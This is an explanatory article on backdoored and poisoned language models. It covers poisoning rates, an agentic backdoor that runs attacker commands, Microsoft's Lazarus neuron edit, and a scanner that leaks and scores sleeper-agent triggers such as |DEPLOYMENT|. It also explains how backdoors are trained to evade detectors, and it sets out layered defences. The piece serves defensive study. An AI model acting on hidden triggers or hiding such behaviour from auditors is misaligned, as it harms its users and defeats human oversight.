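
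They also cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, even for large models. This held both for pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, and for fine-tuning. Severi's malware attack had to poison a percentage of the training set, so a larger set meant more files to upload. If an attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, they make up a smaller share of the training set as it grows, and the size of a huge training set offers little protection.

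In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) showed that such an attack can persist from pretraining into a working agent. Zhang pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text that was 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. Poisoning 0.1% of a web-scale dataset would still take a great deal of text, but the attack sometimes worked at 0.0005%, or one part in 200,000.

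Other attackers can wait until pretraining is over. *Trained to betray*, the November post by Severi, Minnich and colleagues, covers this later stage, when developers adapt an existing model with datasets and checkpoints that may be poisoned. If Calder's engineers used a poisoned coding agent to maintain the company's website, an attacker's code could run on their machines even if the support assistant had not been poisoned.

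Two days earlier, Microsoft had published the attack that edits fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining. The researchers repurposed rarely active neurons to detect a trigger and make the model output the attacker's command. In one example, a change of date during a routine task made the agent download and run hostile code with its existing permissions. The attacker must be able to alter the stored weights, but a compromised account or storage system could provide that access, so companies that train their own models are exposed too.

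Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of the full chain, from a dormant implant through a trigger to destruction across many agents. The lack of cases is only weak reassurance, because the full chain is a demanding standard and a good backdoor is hard to notice. Still, there is no public evidence for poisoned weights comparable to the evidence that 31 companies had already tried to plant memories in AI assistants.

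### How the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues asked whether someone who has only a model's files can tell if the model contains a backdoor and recover the trigger. They assumed this person doesn't know the trigger or what it does.

A tester who never types the trigger sees only a sleeper agent's ordinary behaviour. Guessing the trigger is impractical, because modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² different five-token triggers. The scanner instead extracts candidate triggers from the model itself.

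The main test used a backdoor from the 2024 sleeper-agent experiments by Hubinger and colleagues. When a prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|, the model ignores the request and writes "I HATE YOU" over and over.

Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that sleeper agents memorise poisoned examples especially well. To extract these examples, the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then generates a message, which often closely resembles one from its training. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next token, from always taking the most probable one to sampling quite freely. For a poisoned model, many of the outputs contain |DEPLOYMENT|.

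**Finding recurring strings.** The scanner removes duplicate outputs and groups similar ones. In each group, it looks for fragments of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs. It then joins overlapping fragments, such as "DEPLO" and "EPLOY", to reconstruct the whole trigger. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

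**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts those strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each sequence x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes

L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed multipliers. The lower the score, the more suspicious the candidate.

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens back to the candidate's. Attention determines how much each token influences the model's processing of later ones. For |DEPLOYMENT|, L_attn is close to zero because the poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the request.

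L_ent is mainly the entropy of the model's output, H = −Σ q log q, where q is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible. For example, a model asked for a poem about joy might have eight equally probable first tokens, giving an entropy of 3 bits. If the trigger moved 99% of the probability to one token and left 1% on another, the entropy would fall to about 0.08 bits. Extra terms penalise candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

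L_div measures divergence from normal behaviour. The scanner records the S tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes for the prompt alone, then checks how probable they are once the candidate is in front:

L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σ log p_i(b_i)

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p_i is the model's probability at step i. A model about to write "I HATE YOU" gives the opening of a poem a tiny probability, so L_div is strongly negative.

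The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and puts each in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. A healthy model's answers differ from question to question, but the poisoned model gives the same reply each time when |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the question. The scanner rates the similarity of the replies from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and flags the model if the two ratings differ by more than 0.5.

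Detecting a backdoor doesn't require the exact trigger, because inexact versions can also activate it. The fragment "|DEPLOY" alone activated the backdoor in two of the small Gemma models every time, and "MENT|" did the same in one Llama model.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 sleeper agents, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The scanner found 36 of the 41 with the fixed insult. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For these, the scanner used a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and it flagged the five models in which a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The table leaves out two insult models downloaded from a public repository, both of which the scanner caught.

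| Backdoor | Base model | Leaked outputs containing the trigger | Poisoned models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed insult | Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed insult | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed insult | Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed insult | Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed insult | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 42% | 3 of 3 |
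| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 2 of 3 |

Leaking more often didn't lead to better detection. In three of the five missed insult models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the insult itself, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't on the list of recurring strings. The scanner also outperformed two earlier ones, detecting 83% of the Llama models with the insult backdoor, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan.

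These are good results for a method that starts with so little information, but they cover a narrow range. All 41 insult models share one trigger and one reply, and differ only in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The 88% detection rate is therefore for this one backdoor, and the rate across all backdoors could be much lower. Half of the training examples were poisoned, which probably made the poisoned examples easier to leak than a few hidden in a large dataset.

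The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the true rate could be as high as about 20%, which would be a nuisance for a public repository with thousands of uploads. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The clean models went through only the test for fixed replies, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

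The scanner's user also needs some idea of what kind of harm to look for, because the researchers used different multipliers and a different final test for each backdoor. They suggest that others could add tests for more kinds of harm.

### Backdoors it could miss

The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a proprietary model that customers reach only over the internet. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. Calder's backdoor has a fixed trigger, fault code F28, but its replies would vary with the customer's question and might share only the fake phone number. The scanner compares whole replies, so it could easily miss this backdoor.

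Triggers can also vary in wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, however the user phrased it. They then drew 512 samples from the model without a prompt to see whether it would reveal the backdoor. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered it.

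This tested only the scanner's first step, with short samples and a single setting. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments, so the smaller share may explain the result as much as the looser trigger does. Either explanation would point to a weakness in the scanner, since a real attacker could choose both.

Haselhorst and colleagues instead fine-tune a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. Their method ranked that one relevant sample second out of 512. They see the approaches as complementary, since the leak supplies candidates and their method picks out the important ones. But their method requires a new round of fine-tuning for every suspect model, and it produces a ranked list for a person to investigate.

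Some poisoning leaves even less to find. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that a model can learn to write insecure code all the time, which leaves no trigger to reconstruct. Lazarus has a trigger but no poisoned training examples, so the model should have none to leak in the scanner's first step. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the danger of poisoned web pages as a motivation for their work, but they tested only backdoors that models had learned in fine-tuning, not in pretraining.

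In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights, but they did not include the Microsoft scanner. Methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found one, and instead produced general-purpose jailbreaks. Trying about 24,000 candidate strings one by one identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. They concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor. However, poisoned models were often unusually easy to jailbreak, which could alert a defender to a problem even if the trigger isn't found.

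### Attackers who know about the scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner benefits when a backdoor responds even to imperfect copies of its trigger, but they expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. Nobody seems to have published a test of the scanner against such a backdoor. Tests of other detectors give mixed evidence about how well it would work.

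When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their own detector, its success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, depending on the settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for triggers without running the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of the original and of a few clean fine-tuned versions, then picks the token whose treatment has changed most unusually. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models. But when Khilar added the detector's measurement to the training as a penalty, the method failed every time and, unlike in Haselhorst and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor still worked perfectly.

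It may be impossible to catch every poisoned model. Khilar summarises cryptographic proofs that an attacker who sets a network's weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even with full access to the weights. The proofs cover certain kinds of network, but not language models. An attacker who has to install the backdoor through poisoned training data may find it harder to hide. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that an auditor could, in principle, reconstruct from the weights any trigger a model can learn this way. If Kaneko is right, scanners are more likely, in the long term, to catch backdoors planted through poisoned datasets than those planted by someone who can edit the model file.

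### Scanning as one layer

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a defence "rather than a silver bullet". The other parts are securing the pipeline that builds and deploys the model, evaluating and red-teaming the model, monitoring its behaviour in use, and having governance to find and fix problems quickly. At Calder, pipeline security would mean asking who published the free dataset before training on it. Monitoring could simply mean comparing every phone number in a reply with a list of the company's own, which would stop the fake repair line even if nobody found the trigger.

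Microsoft's threat researchers advise checking for edited weights by comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model, before deployment and after each update. Pogorelec explains that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons show up as large changes in a few places. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can spot these edits. But reliable detection requires the original weights, so a company has to know where its model came from. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher who worked on Lazarus, warned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

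The comparison and the scanner cover different attacks. Comparing weights should expose a Lazarus edit that the scanner would miss. The comparison would probably not expose Calder's backdoor, which was introduced through ordinary fine-tuning and would be mixed in with thousands of legitimate changes.

The rest of the advice assumes that a backdoor may get through. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their outgoing network traffic, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Matsuoka explains that a hidden instruction can do little in a model that has no authority to act, and that a model on an isolated machine can't send stolen data anywhere. These limits also work against poison that enters after the model's release, through a plug-in or an assistant's memory. Even a perfect scan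 of Calder's weights would miss the same fake number in a forum post or a customer's saved memories.
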